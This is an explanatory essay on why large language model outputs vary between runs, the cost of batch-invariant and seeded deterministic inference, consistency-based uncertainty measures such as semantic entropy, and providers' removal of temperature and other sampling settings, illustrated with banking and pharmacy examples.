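Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time in *LLM-42*, then again under ordinary traffic. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged almost immediately after the first difference.

Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so the answers were still consistent at this point, even though their wording had changed.

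Other tests suggest that server load changes wording far more often than answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding at three levels of server load. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Qi and colleagues found that changing the batch altered the model's instruction to another piece of software in 2 of 188 requests.

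Even these low rates would be uncomfortable for a bank. If 1% to 2.5% of loan decisions depended on server load, as the answers to the mathematics problems did, 1,000 to 2,500 of every 100,000 decisions would be affected. The problem may be worse with reasoning models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities in these models. Across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9%, even with greedy decoding. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all of this variation.

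### What it costs to make output repeatable

The direct fix is batch-invariant computation, in which the software adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With this fix, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's completions were identical. This method is slower because the software can no longer pick the fastest order for each batch. In the lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

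LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* soon reported that deterministic inference slowed the serving software SGLang by an average of 34%. Part of the apparent improvement over Thinking Machines Lab's result may come from differences between the tests. LMSYS timed 256 requests with inputs and outputs of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, while Thinking Machines Lab's outputs were about 100 tokens long.

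Later measurements on bigger models were less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant computation cut a server's text output by up to 74%. Gond and colleagues showed that it can also slow down responses for people who never asked for repeatability. A server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second, but the rate dropped to about 415 when one of the 11 needed repeatable output, because the whole batch then had to use the slower routines.

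Newer methods avoid much of this slowdown. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast routines but generate text in batches of a fixed size, filling empty places with dummy entries so that the order of addition never changes. Xin and colleagues found that many fast routines already give the same result in any batch, and that results vary because the software switches between routines as the batch changes. They therefore choose the routines in advance for the expected traffic. Their system took 4% to 17% longer per token than ordinary serving, while the repeatable modes already built into SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long. Qi and colleagues report less than 1% extra delay for one version of their method, though they compared it with a standard research framework rather than a tuned commercial server.

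Companies have begun to adopt the idea. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese developer's report on its open model, states that the system includes batch-invariant routines and that their overhead during text generation is negligible. Overhead is therefore a weaker objection to repeatable output than it was in 2025, although the fastest methods are still research systems.

Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only when the model weights, hardware, software and division of work among processors stay the same. An auditor could replay a three-year-old decision only if someone had kept all of these. In SGLang and vLLM, the operator must also turn on the repeatable mode when starting the server, so a bank that rents a model depends on the provider to do it.

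The guarantee also covers only identical input, which seriously limits the argument about treating like cases alike. Two applicants in the same financial position will still have different names and dates, and perhaps differently worded letters. According to *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. Slightly altering the prompts raised those figures to 57% and 27%. Many of the extra differences may be harmless rewording, but batch-invariant computation would not remove them. A bank that wants similar applicants to get the same decision has to test variations of the same application as well as exact repeats.

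### Repeating a random draw exactly

Repeatability doesn't depend on temperature alone. Thinking Machines Lab's 80 completions show that output can vary between runs even at temperature 0. Fixing the random seed can make output repeatable at a high temperature.

SGLang lets developers attach a seed to each request. The software uses the seed to compute a random-looking number for every candidate token, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If these numbers follow the right distribution, the software picks each token in proportion to its probability across many seeds. With the same seed and input, it picks the same token every time. Xin and colleagues tested their own version of seeded sampling on 512 answers generated at a temperature of 1, and all 512 were identical in different batches.

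A seed fixes the random number but not the probabilities, so repeatable answers also require batch-invariant computation. Suppose the program picks answer A whenever its random number is below A's probability, and the seed yields 0.6000. If A's probability is 0.6001 in one batch and 0.5999 in another, the program picks A in the first batch and a different answer in the second. Xin and colleagues found that even in SGLang's mode designed for repeatability, seeded answers changed when another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

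Fixed seeds are useful to deployers of reasoning models, which often do worse with greedy decoding. With a fixed seed, deployers could sample at the recommended temperature and still reproduce any answer. But fixing the seed doesn't favor the more probable answer, so a model that gives answer A a higher probability than answer B may still return B to everyone who sends the same input with that seed.

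Supporters of fixed output tend to group together two aims, making decisions replayable and treating identical applications alike. If the bank draws a new seed for each request and records it, an auditor can replay every decision, but two identical applications may still get different results. Using one seed for everyone would give identical applications the same result, though that result would still depend on which seed the bank happened to choose.

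### The evidence from finance

Khatchadourian and Franco tested how repeatable five models' outputs are on three financial tasks: answering questions about the annual filings of large US banks, writing SQL database queries, and summarizing information for clients. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for 480 runs in total. The table gives the share of identical outputs at each temperature.

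| Model | Questions on filings (0 → 0.2) | SQL queries (0 → 0.2) | Client summaries (0 → 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 56% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% → 88% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% → 56% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% → 25% | 100% → 100% | 88% → 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% → 12.5% | 12.5% → 31% | 12.5% → 12.5% |

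Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work and treat the 120-billion-parameter model as non-compliant. Sixteen runs per condition is a small sample for such a strong conclusion. The 12.5% is 2 runs out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%. The perfect scores are uncertain too, because a model that matched 95% of the time would still get 16 out of 16 in 44% of such tests. The difference between the smallest and largest models is too big to be chance, but the test can't show that the small ones always give the same answer.

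The criterion was also very strict. Two outputs counted as identical only if they matched character for character, so two SQL queries could count as different even if they returned the same total. Yet the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, asks for "consistent and traceable decision-making" in the guidance that Khatchadourian and Franco quote. A bank could meet that standard even if the wording of its explanations varied, as long as the decisions matched and it kept good records.

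The claim that large models are inherently unrepeatable is the weakest part of the study. Khatchadourian and Franco say that GPT-OSS-120B fails regardless of configuration, but they did not test it with batch-invariant computation. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* lists GPT-OSS-120B among the models on which developers have verified this repeatable mode. Thinking Machines Lab also got 1,000 identical answers from a model nearly twice as large. The low score is probably due more to how the service ran the model than to its size. Khatchadourian and Franco work for IBM, which makes Granite-3-8B and runs the cloud service that hosted four of the five models. Qwen2.5-7B, which IBM does not make, did equally well at temperature 0, but IBM still has a commercial interest in the advice to buy small models.

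Khatchadourian published two follow-ups in 2026, neither of which is an independent replication. One, *Replayable Financial Agents*, analyzed 2,957 runs in which models used software tools to investigate made-up transaction alerts and data errors. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same decision in every run on 100% of the alerts and 94% of the data errors. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 82% and 84%. This looks like the earlier pattern, but Qwen ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, while the requests to Claude left the temperature at its default. The software also filled in a standard decision when it couldn't find one in a model's output, so some of the matches may be artificial.

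The second follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), tested more recent models. In July 2026, it ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 such cases, without setting a temperature. Agreement on the decision averaged 95% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. Large models can therefore be fairly consistent in their decisions without greedy decoding. A supporter of fixed output could reply that this isn't consistent enough, because these averages mean that up to about one case in six had a run that disagreed with the other two.

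An auditor who compared only the models' decisions would also miss differences in how the models reached them. Agreement on the full sequence of lookups, including what the model searched for and what came back, was only 52% and 45%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 passed the problem to a human in all three runs, but its search for similar past problems found nothing in one run and a record of 50 earlier cases in the other two.

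Replay also depends on a complete log. In a separate test of 48 runs, Khatchadourian deleted the first lookup from every log, but the agreement score stayed at 100% because every log was missing the same information.

### Whether repetition hides doubt

The main objection to fixed output is that it can make a model look certain when it is not, which is why Joshi and colleagues want systems to keep and measure the variation. Asked the same question five times, a repeatable system gives five matching answers whether the model's probabilities are split 60/40 or 99/1. In Swoopes and colleagues' study, some participants who saw ten matching answers took them as a sign that the model was confident. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge a related limit in their own work: "we measure repeatability, not correctness."

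Supporters of fixed output can reply that a deployer can measure uncertainty and still allow audits. The bank could generate 20 answers at a temperature of 1 under 20 recorded seeds, find that 12 favor approval and 8 refusal, and attach that split to the decision as a measure of uncertainty. An auditor who reruns the same seeds on a repeatable system will get the same split.

Khatchadourian and Franco come close to this when they recommend requiring several runs to agree before a bank makes a high-stakes decision. But they also recommend temperature 0 and a fixed seed. On a system that repeats perfectly, runs under those settings always agree, even when the model's top answers are almost equally probable. The check is useful only if the runs use different seeds and a temperature above 0.

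Gond and colleagues' system makes it easier to combine the two approaches by applying repeatability only to the requests that need it. It generates text in the usual fast way, recomputes the selected requests in fixed-size blocks, and goes back to correct any token that doesn't match. A deployer could make the answer it acts on repeatable and sample freely elsewhere, though the uncertainty estimate would then vary slightly between audits.

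Generating 20 answers takes roughly 20 times as much computation as generating one, a far larger increase than most of the slowdowns from batch-invariant computation. A deployer under pressure to save money might therefore choose the repeatable answer and skip the sampling. Even if the deployer does both, this addresses the objection only for people who see the split. If the 12-to-8 split stays in the audit log and the loan officer sees only a firm, unchanging recommendation, the officer has no more reason to doubt it than before.

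## The case for sampling several answers and reporting how far they agree

Joshi and colleagues think the loan officer needs to see a split such as 12 approvals to 8 refusals, because how much a model's answers vary is evidence of its confidence.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a model for the starting dose of a drug, and the system samples ten answers at a temperature of 1. Six give 5 mg, three give 10 mg and one gives 50 mg. If the system showed only 5 mg, the pharmacist wouldn't know that the model had also given two other doses. Seeing all ten answers would give the pharmacist a reason to look up the dose.

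### The argument and the rhetoric

Joshi and colleagues separate three goals that people often lump together as reproducibility. Bitwise determinism means that repeated runs give identical output, down to the last bit. Distributional reproducibility means that repeated sampling gives answers in about the same proportions. Semantic stability means that answers stay consistent even when the question is slightly reworded.

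The dose question shows that meeting one of these goals does not guarantee the others. If another ten samples again split roughly six, three and one, the distribution is reproducible. The meaning is still unstable, because the dose varies from 5 mg to 50 mg. Greedy decoding on a repeatable server would produce bit-for-bit identical output and hide that instability.

Joshi and colleagues want most systems to aim for stable proportions and stable meaning. They oppose making identical output the default everywhere, but accept that it is essential for testing software updates, forensic and scientific audits, and some kinds of training. They would therefore agree that a bank needs to replay its decisions.

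They go much further in their language, writing that "deterministic inference kills" and calling variability the heartbeat of artificial cognition. This conflates greedy decoding, which discards every answer but one, with batch-invariant computation, which also works with sampling, as Xin and colleagues showed with seeded answers. Their argument is a reason not to rely on a single greedy answer, but it doesn't count against repeatability.

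The experiments provide weaker support than they seem to. In one, Joshi and colleagues reworded the inputs of four language classification tasks and measured how much of their original accuracy models kept. Claude kept 85% to 91% with sampling and 79% to 82% with greedy decoding, but this compares a majority vote over ten sampled answers with a single greedy answer. Sampling ten answers with recorded seeds on a repeatable server would give the same benefit.

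On reasoning problems, they counted a model as correct if any of 16 sampled answers was right. One of the three test sets consisted of yes-or-no questions, and tossing a coin would solve more than 99.9% of those by this standard. The numbers are also unreliable because the caption of the table summarizing these results describes its values as "simulated", and a graph of accuracy against the number of samples is labeled "Placeholder".

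If a model answers 50 mg 10% of the time, greedy decoding will normally never reveal that answer, but ten samples will include it at least once 65% of the time. Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to safety tests. If a harmful answer comes up in 1% of samples, a test of one greedy answer will usually miss it, but a user who generates 16 answers has a 15% chance of seeing it. However, a product that always gives the greedy answer would not show the harmful one for that exact prompt, which is a point in favor of fixed output.

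### Turning several answers into a score

Consistency-based uncertainty estimation starts by sampling several answers to the same question. The methods differ in how they compare them.

The simplest method is to count matching answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it mainly to improve accuracy. They had models write out their reasoning up to 40 times per problem and kept the most common final answer. One problem asked for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled runs reached the correct answer, 25 miles, through different reasoning.

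Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to rise with agreement, and they suggested using agreement as an estimate of uncertainty. Deployers can calculate it even if the provider doesn't return token probabilities. Adding those probabilities to the vote made little difference on school mathematics problems, where weighting each run by its length-adjusted probability gave 74.1% accuracy and plain counting gave 74.4%.

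Counting works when the answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, but a biography or a discharge letter has no single answer to count. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a way to check such texts sentence by sentence. The system generates the passage it will show the user, samples more passages from the same prompt, and scores how well they support each sentence of the original. For example, a biography might say that someone was born in Leeds and has a degree from Glasgow. If nine of ten resampled biographies also give Leeds but only one mentions the degree, the sentence about the birthplace scores well and the one about the degree looks doubtful.

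*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), a survey, lists several ways to score this support. Software can count recurring word sequences, compare numerical representations of the texts, or check whether the passages lead to the same answers to a set of questions. It can also use a classifier that judges whether one text implies another, or ask a language model. In the original tests, on 238 GPT-3 passages mostly about people, asking a language model worked best but took a lot of computation. Checking eight sentences against ten samples, for example, requires 80 extra judgments. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later method, includes a module that needs less computation. It counts words across the samples and flags rare ones as suspicious.

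Semantic entropy compares whole answers by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compute it in three steps. They sample a set of answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" therefore go together when the question is about France's capital. A small classifier makes these judgments. The formula for the last step is:

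SE = −sum_c p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If a provider doesn't return token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace p(c). The result is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups or more evenly among them. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate grouping with a model that answers "Paris" with 50% probability, "It's Paris" with 40% and "London" with 10%. As three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the two versions of Paris lowers it to 0.33, because most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording. If the middle answer were "Rome" instead, the entropy would stay at 0.94.

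In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use such measures to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. These are only some of a model's errors, since it can also repeat the same mistake every time.

Average pairwise similarity measures agreement without sorting the answers into groups. In *SIMBA UQ*, Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) score the similarity of each pair of answers from 0 to 1, then use each answer's average similarity to the others as its confidence. One of their similarity measures divides the number of distinct words two answers share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. This measure also works on database queries, where a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may be of little use. They can also train a model on a small set of examples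 with known correct answers to convert the similarities into a probability that an answer is correct.

Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, average over all pairs instead, which gives one score for the whole question. For the dose question, suppose the similarity is 1 when two answers give the same dose and 0 when they don't. The methods then give these results:

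| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 6 of 10 answers | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.90 nats |
| Average similarity of a 5 mg answer to the rest | 5 of the 9 other answers match | 0.56 |
| Average similarity over all pairs | 18 of 45 pairs match | 0.40 |

These numbers are on different scales, so a pharmacist who saw "0.60" from one product and "0.40" from another could wrongly conclude that the models differed. The measures also capture different information. Agreement is 0.6 whether the other four answers all give the same dose or four different ones, but semantic entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second.

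Hobelsberger and colleagues also combine agreement with expressed confidence. They ask the model to give a confidence percentage with each sampled answer, add up the percentages for the majority answer, and divide by the total for all answers. If the model gives 90% for each 5 mg answer, 80% for each 10 mg answer and 60% for the 50 mg answer, the score is 540/840, or 64%. But if all ten answers agree, the score is 100% even if the model gives only 20% for each one.

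### Why a score needs its sampling settings

All of these scores depend on the decoding settings as well as the model. To see how much, suppose that each dose is a single token and that the model's probabilities are exactly 60%, 30% and 10%. Changing only the temperature gives the following:

| Temperature | Share of 5 mg answers | Semantic entropy (nats) | Chance that all ten samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
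| 2 | 47% | 1.04 | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.59 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.14 | 73% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A hospital that referred every question with entropy above 0.5 nats to a person would refer this one at T = 1 but not at T = 0.2. Lowering top-p can also reduce the entropy. With top-p at 0.7, the default that Bhattacharjya and colleagues used for sampling, the 50 mg answer could never appear at T = 1, and the entropy would fall to 0.64. A score therefore can't be interpreted without the temperature and top-p used to produce it, and a threshold set under one configuration doesn't carry over to another.

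The number of samples matters too. If six of ten answers match, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 31% to 83%, so a pharmacist shouldn't read much into the difference between six matches and seven.

The displayed answer and the samples can use different settings. The displayed answer should be the model's best attempt, which often favors a low temperature, while the samples have to vary enough to reveal alternatives. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that also take images, audio and video, uses a temperature of 0.01 for the answer and 1 for the measurement samples.

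More varied samples don't always give a better measure of uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues found that raising the temperature made samples more diverse but less accurate. For the model and trivia questions they tested, semantic entropy best separated right answers from wrong ones at a temperature of 0.5. Bhattacharjya and colleagues sampled at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and suggested that a system could use the answers from higher temperatures only to score those from lower ones.

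Separate settings let a deployer keep the displayed answer fixed and still measure uncertainty, but the agreement figure can mislead when greedy decoding produces a minority answer. If the screen showed 10 mg beside "60% agreement", the pharmacist would take the figure as support for 10 mg, when 60% of the samples were 5 mg. The product should report how many samples match the displayed answer, in this case three of ten. If a model's provider accepts only a temperature of 1, the deployer could display the most common sampled answer instead.

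### What a product can do with the score

The most open option is to show the pharmacist all three answers, 5 mg, 10 mg and 50 mg, with the number of samples behind each, so that the pharmacist can check them against a reference. This preserves the most important detail, that one of the alternatives is ten times the leading dose. Semantic entropy does not capture this, because it scores a split between 5 mg and 6 mg the same as a split between 5 mg and 500 mg. In a dosing product, one sample that gives a dangerous answer may deserve more attention than three that give a harmless one.

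A shorter option is to show one answer with a count, such as "6 of 10 sampled answers gave this dose". The count is better than "60% confident", which sounds like a 60% chance of being right, because agreement between samples may not justify that reading. Either display depends on readers using it well, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment many people simply went with the majority.

The product could also decline to answer when the samples disagree too much. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* says semantic entropy can readily be used as a safety gate in clinical workflows. That seems optimistic, since a hospital would first have to choose a threshold by testing the system on questions with known answers. A strict threshold lets fewer doubtful answers through but leaves more questions unanswered.

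For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest a cautious rule that estimates uncertainty separately from disagreement among samples and from the model's own token probabilities, then uses the higher estimate. This reduces the chance of accepting an uncertain answer, but again means answering fewer questions.

A system can pass uncertain cases to a person or, as Lau and colleagues suggest, to a larger model, instead of leaving the user with no answer. Passing cases to a person works only if someone has time to review them. If the threshold flags 15% of a hospital's 1,000 daily questions, staff must review 150 cases a day. They should also see the competing answers, because they wouldn't know what to check from an uncertainty warning alone.

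### Cost, long answers and grouping errors

Servers can generate ten answers in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait ten times as long, but the deployer still pays for about ten times the computation. Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 runs gave most of the improvement in accuracy they got from 40, and Kuhn and colleagues report that fewer than 20 samples are often enough for semantic entropy. Comparing the answers adds little computation, because the classifier is small and needs to check each new answer against only one member of each existing group.

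A deployer can also save money by sampling only when the stakes justify it, or by drawing three answers first and continuing only if they differ. With the dose probabilities above, however, the first three answers would all match 24% of the time, and the system would stop without finding any disagreement. Joshi and colleagues suggest probing deployed systems with multiple samples from time to time. That would help a deployer monitor the system, but the pharmacist would learn nothing from it about the question at hand.

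The extra computation is harder to avoid with reasoning models. Sampling ten short conclusions from one chain of reasoning would take much less computation than ten full runs, but the conclusions could all agree even if ten fresh chains would have split 6/3/1. Each sample therefore needs its own chain of reasoning.

Long answers raise a different problem because they can agree on some points and not on others. Ten discharge letters might all give the same diagnosis and name the same drug, but list two different doses and four different follow-up dates between them. A method that groups whole letters could still put each in its own group, which would give the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats. That score would not show that the letters agree on the diagnosis and the drug, or that they disagree on the dose.

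Checking each sentence, as *SelfCheckGPT* does, locates disagreement more precisely. It works less well for a sentence such as "Take 5 mg daily and return on May 3", where the dose may be right and the date wrong. Splitting the text into single facts and checking each one solves this, but it multiplies the number of comparisons. It also requires a rule for omissions. If one letter gives a follow-up date and another leaves it out, the two don't contradict each other, but a method that looks for support may count the omission as a sign of doubt.

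Finally, software can group answers wrongly. When Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier against 300 answers labeled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on the other. One mistake can change a score considerably. If the classifier treated 5 mg and 10 mg as equivalent, the dose question would go from 6/3/1 to 9/1, raising agreement to 0.9 and lowering semantic entropy to 0.33. If it instead split the 5 mg answers into two groups of three because of their wording, agreement would fall to 0.3 and entropy would rise to 1.31.

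Measures based on shared words are especially risky with numbers. "Take 5 mg twice daily" and "Take 50 mg twice daily" share four of their six distinct words, so they get a similarity of 0.67 even though the doses differ tenfold. A deployer can avoid much of this problem by asking the model for the drug, amount, unit and frequency in separate fields and comparing those exactly.

Even then, someone has to decide which differences count. "5 mg twice daily" and "10 mg once daily" give the same daily dose, but for some drugs the timing matters. A pharmacist would know when to treat them as the same answer, and the deployer has to build that judgment into the grouping rule for the agreement score to be useful.

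## The case for leaving sampling to the model provider

A deployer can request greedy decoding, or sample ten answers at a chosen temperature, only if the provider accepts those settings. Over 2025 and 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted or removed these settings on their newest models. In their view, the provider knows which settings suit the model, and deployers should steer the model in other ways.

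### How the settings disappeared

Google removed developers' control over sampling in stages. In November 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced thinking_level, a setting that limits how deeply the model reasons before it answers. Developers could still change the temperature, but Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended keeping it at 1.0. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* advised removing temperature, top-p and top-k from every request. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released on July 21, 2026, ignores all three. Google announced that the change would apply to all future Gemini models, and that later generations, presumably including Gemini 4, would return an error instead.

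Anthropic removed the same three settings at once with Claude Opus 4.7, which came out on April 16, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request to that model or a later Opus model fails if it sets any of them to a non-default value. The same is true of Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists sampling settings among those that cause an error. For the company's current top models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit sampling settings.

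The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts sampling settings, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), text from requests that use them might not carry the watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. That suggests another reason for a provider to control sampling, though Anthropic doesn't present it as one there.

At OpenAI, whether deployers can set the temperature depends on whether the model reasons. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano posted an error stating that the model supported only the default of 1. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature and top-p unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so deployers can't set a temperature on them.

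| Model | What happens when a developer sets a custom temperature |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | The request can fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The setting takes effect |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI doesn't support it |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI supports it only with reasoning effort at "none" |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | The request succeeds, but the setting has no effect |
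| Open-weight models on the deployer's own servers | The setting takes effect |

### Why providers want to choose the settings

Google says it optimized Gemini 3's reasoning for the default temperature of 1.0, and that lowering it may cause looping or worse results, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

A low temperature could trap a model in a loop. Suppose a model has just repeated a sentence, and at T = 1 it has a 90% chance of repeating it again and a 10% chance of moving on. On average, it takes 10 opportunities to move on. At T = 0.5, the odds of repeating rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and the average rises to 82 opportunities. At T = 0.2 it is about 59,000, and under greedy decoding the model never moves on.

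A low temperature could also suppress useful steps that are never the most likely choice. Suppose a reasoning model has a 30% chance of going back to check its work after each of ten steps. At T = 1, it checks at least once in 97% of runs. That share falls to 81% at T = 0.5, 13% at T = 0.2 and zero under greedy decoding. If the developer trained the model by rewarding reasoning sampled at T = 1, the model may depend on those checks. Google's guide doesn't explain the cause, so this is only one plausible account.

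Providers also argue that deployers have better tools than sampling settings. Anthropic recommends guiding the model with prompts. Google Cloud suggests setting the thinking level or using a JSON schema, a template the output has to fit.

Instructions can work well when someone can write down a rule. If a bank's model is split 60/40 on whether to approve a loan, an instruction to refuse any applicant whose debt payments exceed 40% of income might move the split to 99/1, and five repeated answers would then all agree 95% of the time. This is a better way to make answers consistent than lowering the temperature, because it changes the model's own probabilities.

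But an instruction doesn't remove the randomness from sampling. Google Cloud overstates the effect when it tells developers to write explicit rules "to ensure determinism". Google gives the same advice elsewhere "to improve determinism", which is more accurate. Instructions also help less when the user would need to know the answer to write them, as when a pharmacist asks for a starting dose.

A schema controls the form of an answer. It can require a dose as a single number in milligrams, which removes differences in wording and makes repeated answers easy to compare, but both 5 and 50 would satisfy it. The thinking level changes how much the model reasons, which may improve the answer, but each run still samples its own chain of reasoning.

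Anthropic also tells developers who used temperature 0 for determinism that it never guaranteed identical outputs, and Thinking Machines Lab's test showed that this is true. But most deployers who lowered the temperature probably wanted fewer conflicting answers, even without a guarantee, and tests by Pinhanez and colleagues suggest that some models did give fewer at lower temperatures.

### Whether lower temperatures reduce accuracy

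There is little evidence that lower temperatures do harm in models that don't write long reasoning. Neither of the Llama models that Pinhanez and colleagues tested was less accurate at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, and greedy decoding made little difference to Qwen2.5-Math's scores. A deployer using models like these could reasonably choose a low temperature for consistency.

Google's warning is better supported for reasoning models. Greedy decoding made the small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 repeat itself endlessly, and *Light-R1* also favors sampling for such models.

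However, these results are about greedy decoding, while Google warned against any temperature below 1.0. *Light-R1* mentions 0.6 as the usual setting for long-reasoning models. In the loop example above, a model at 0.6 would escape at about the 40th opportunity instead of the tenth. That delay is inconvenient, but under greedy decoding the model would never escape. So there is decent evidence for discouraging temperature 0 on reasoning models, and much less for ruling out 0.6.

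It is also unclear how far results from small open models apply to Gemini or Claude. Google's guide gives no figures to support its warning. Outside researchers could have tested the warning on Gemini 3, which still accepted other temperatures, but they can't test it on a model that rejects or ignores the setting. OpenAI's models with a "none" reasoning level allow temperature changes only when they aren't reasoning, which is when the warning matters least. Providers are therefore asking deployers to trust a claim about accuracy that has become harder to check.

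Even if the claim is right on average, the best setting depends on the task. A company that extracts dates from invoices may care more about getting the same result twice than about a model's score on competition mathematics. Measuring uncertainty can require another setting. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results with semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5, and a deployer can't choose that temperature if the provider has locked the model's sampling settings.

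### When a request for temperature 0 has no effect

An error message is inconvenient, but it shows the developer that a setting doesn't work. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a request for temperature 0, then ignores the setting and samples as usual. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, custom frequency and presence penalties, which discourage a model from repeating itself, do cause an error. A developer who removed the penalties and saw the request succeed could easily assume that the temperature had taken effect.

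An intermediary can also hide a provider's refusal to accept custom sampling settings. OpenRouter lets developers reach models from many companies through one interface. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude Sonnet 5 requests with a custom temperature, top-p or top-k will succeed, but that the settings "will be silently ignored". The same request would fail if sent directly to Anthropic.

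Suppose a bank logs "temperature 0" with every loan decision, but the service it uses to reach the model ignores that setting and samples at the model's defaults. An auditor reading the log would conclude that the bank used greedy decoding. If an applicant submitted the same form twice and got two different decisions, the auditor might blame server load instead of sampling.

Whether a setting works can also change from one version of a model to the next. A developer in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* noted that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature because its reasoning effort defaults to "none". Another complained in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that when a request doesn't mention reasoning, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature but GPT-5.5 does not, because their defaults differ. A working request could therefore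 fail after a deployer changed only the model's name.

Deployers can test whether a temperature setting is being ignored by repeatedly asking a question on which the model is nearly undecided. If the model is split 60/40 between two answers at T = 1, 20 repeated answers will all match only about 0.004% of the time, so 20 matching answers at a requested temperature of 0 would be strong evidence that the setting was applied. A question the model answers with 99% certainty is less useful, because 20 answers will all match 82% of the time even if the setting does nothing. Short answers work best, since server load can change the wording of long ones even under greedy decoding. Researchers need the same precaution, because a study that requests temperature 0 from dozens of models, as Akimitsu's did, can compare their consistency fairly only if each of them applied it.

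Top-p and top-k can hide answers in the same way. Google Cloud still lists defaults of 1.0 for temperature, 0.95 for top-p and 64 for top-k on Gemini 3.6 Flash. If the model does sample with those values, a rare answer could be missing from every sample. For example, if the model answers a dose question with probabilities of 60% for 5 mg, 36% for 10 mg and 4% for 50 mg, each as a single token, the first two add up to 96%. That exceeds the 95% cutoff, so top-p removes 50 mg. A hospital could sample a thousand answers without seeing 50 mg, and it can't raise top-p to find out.

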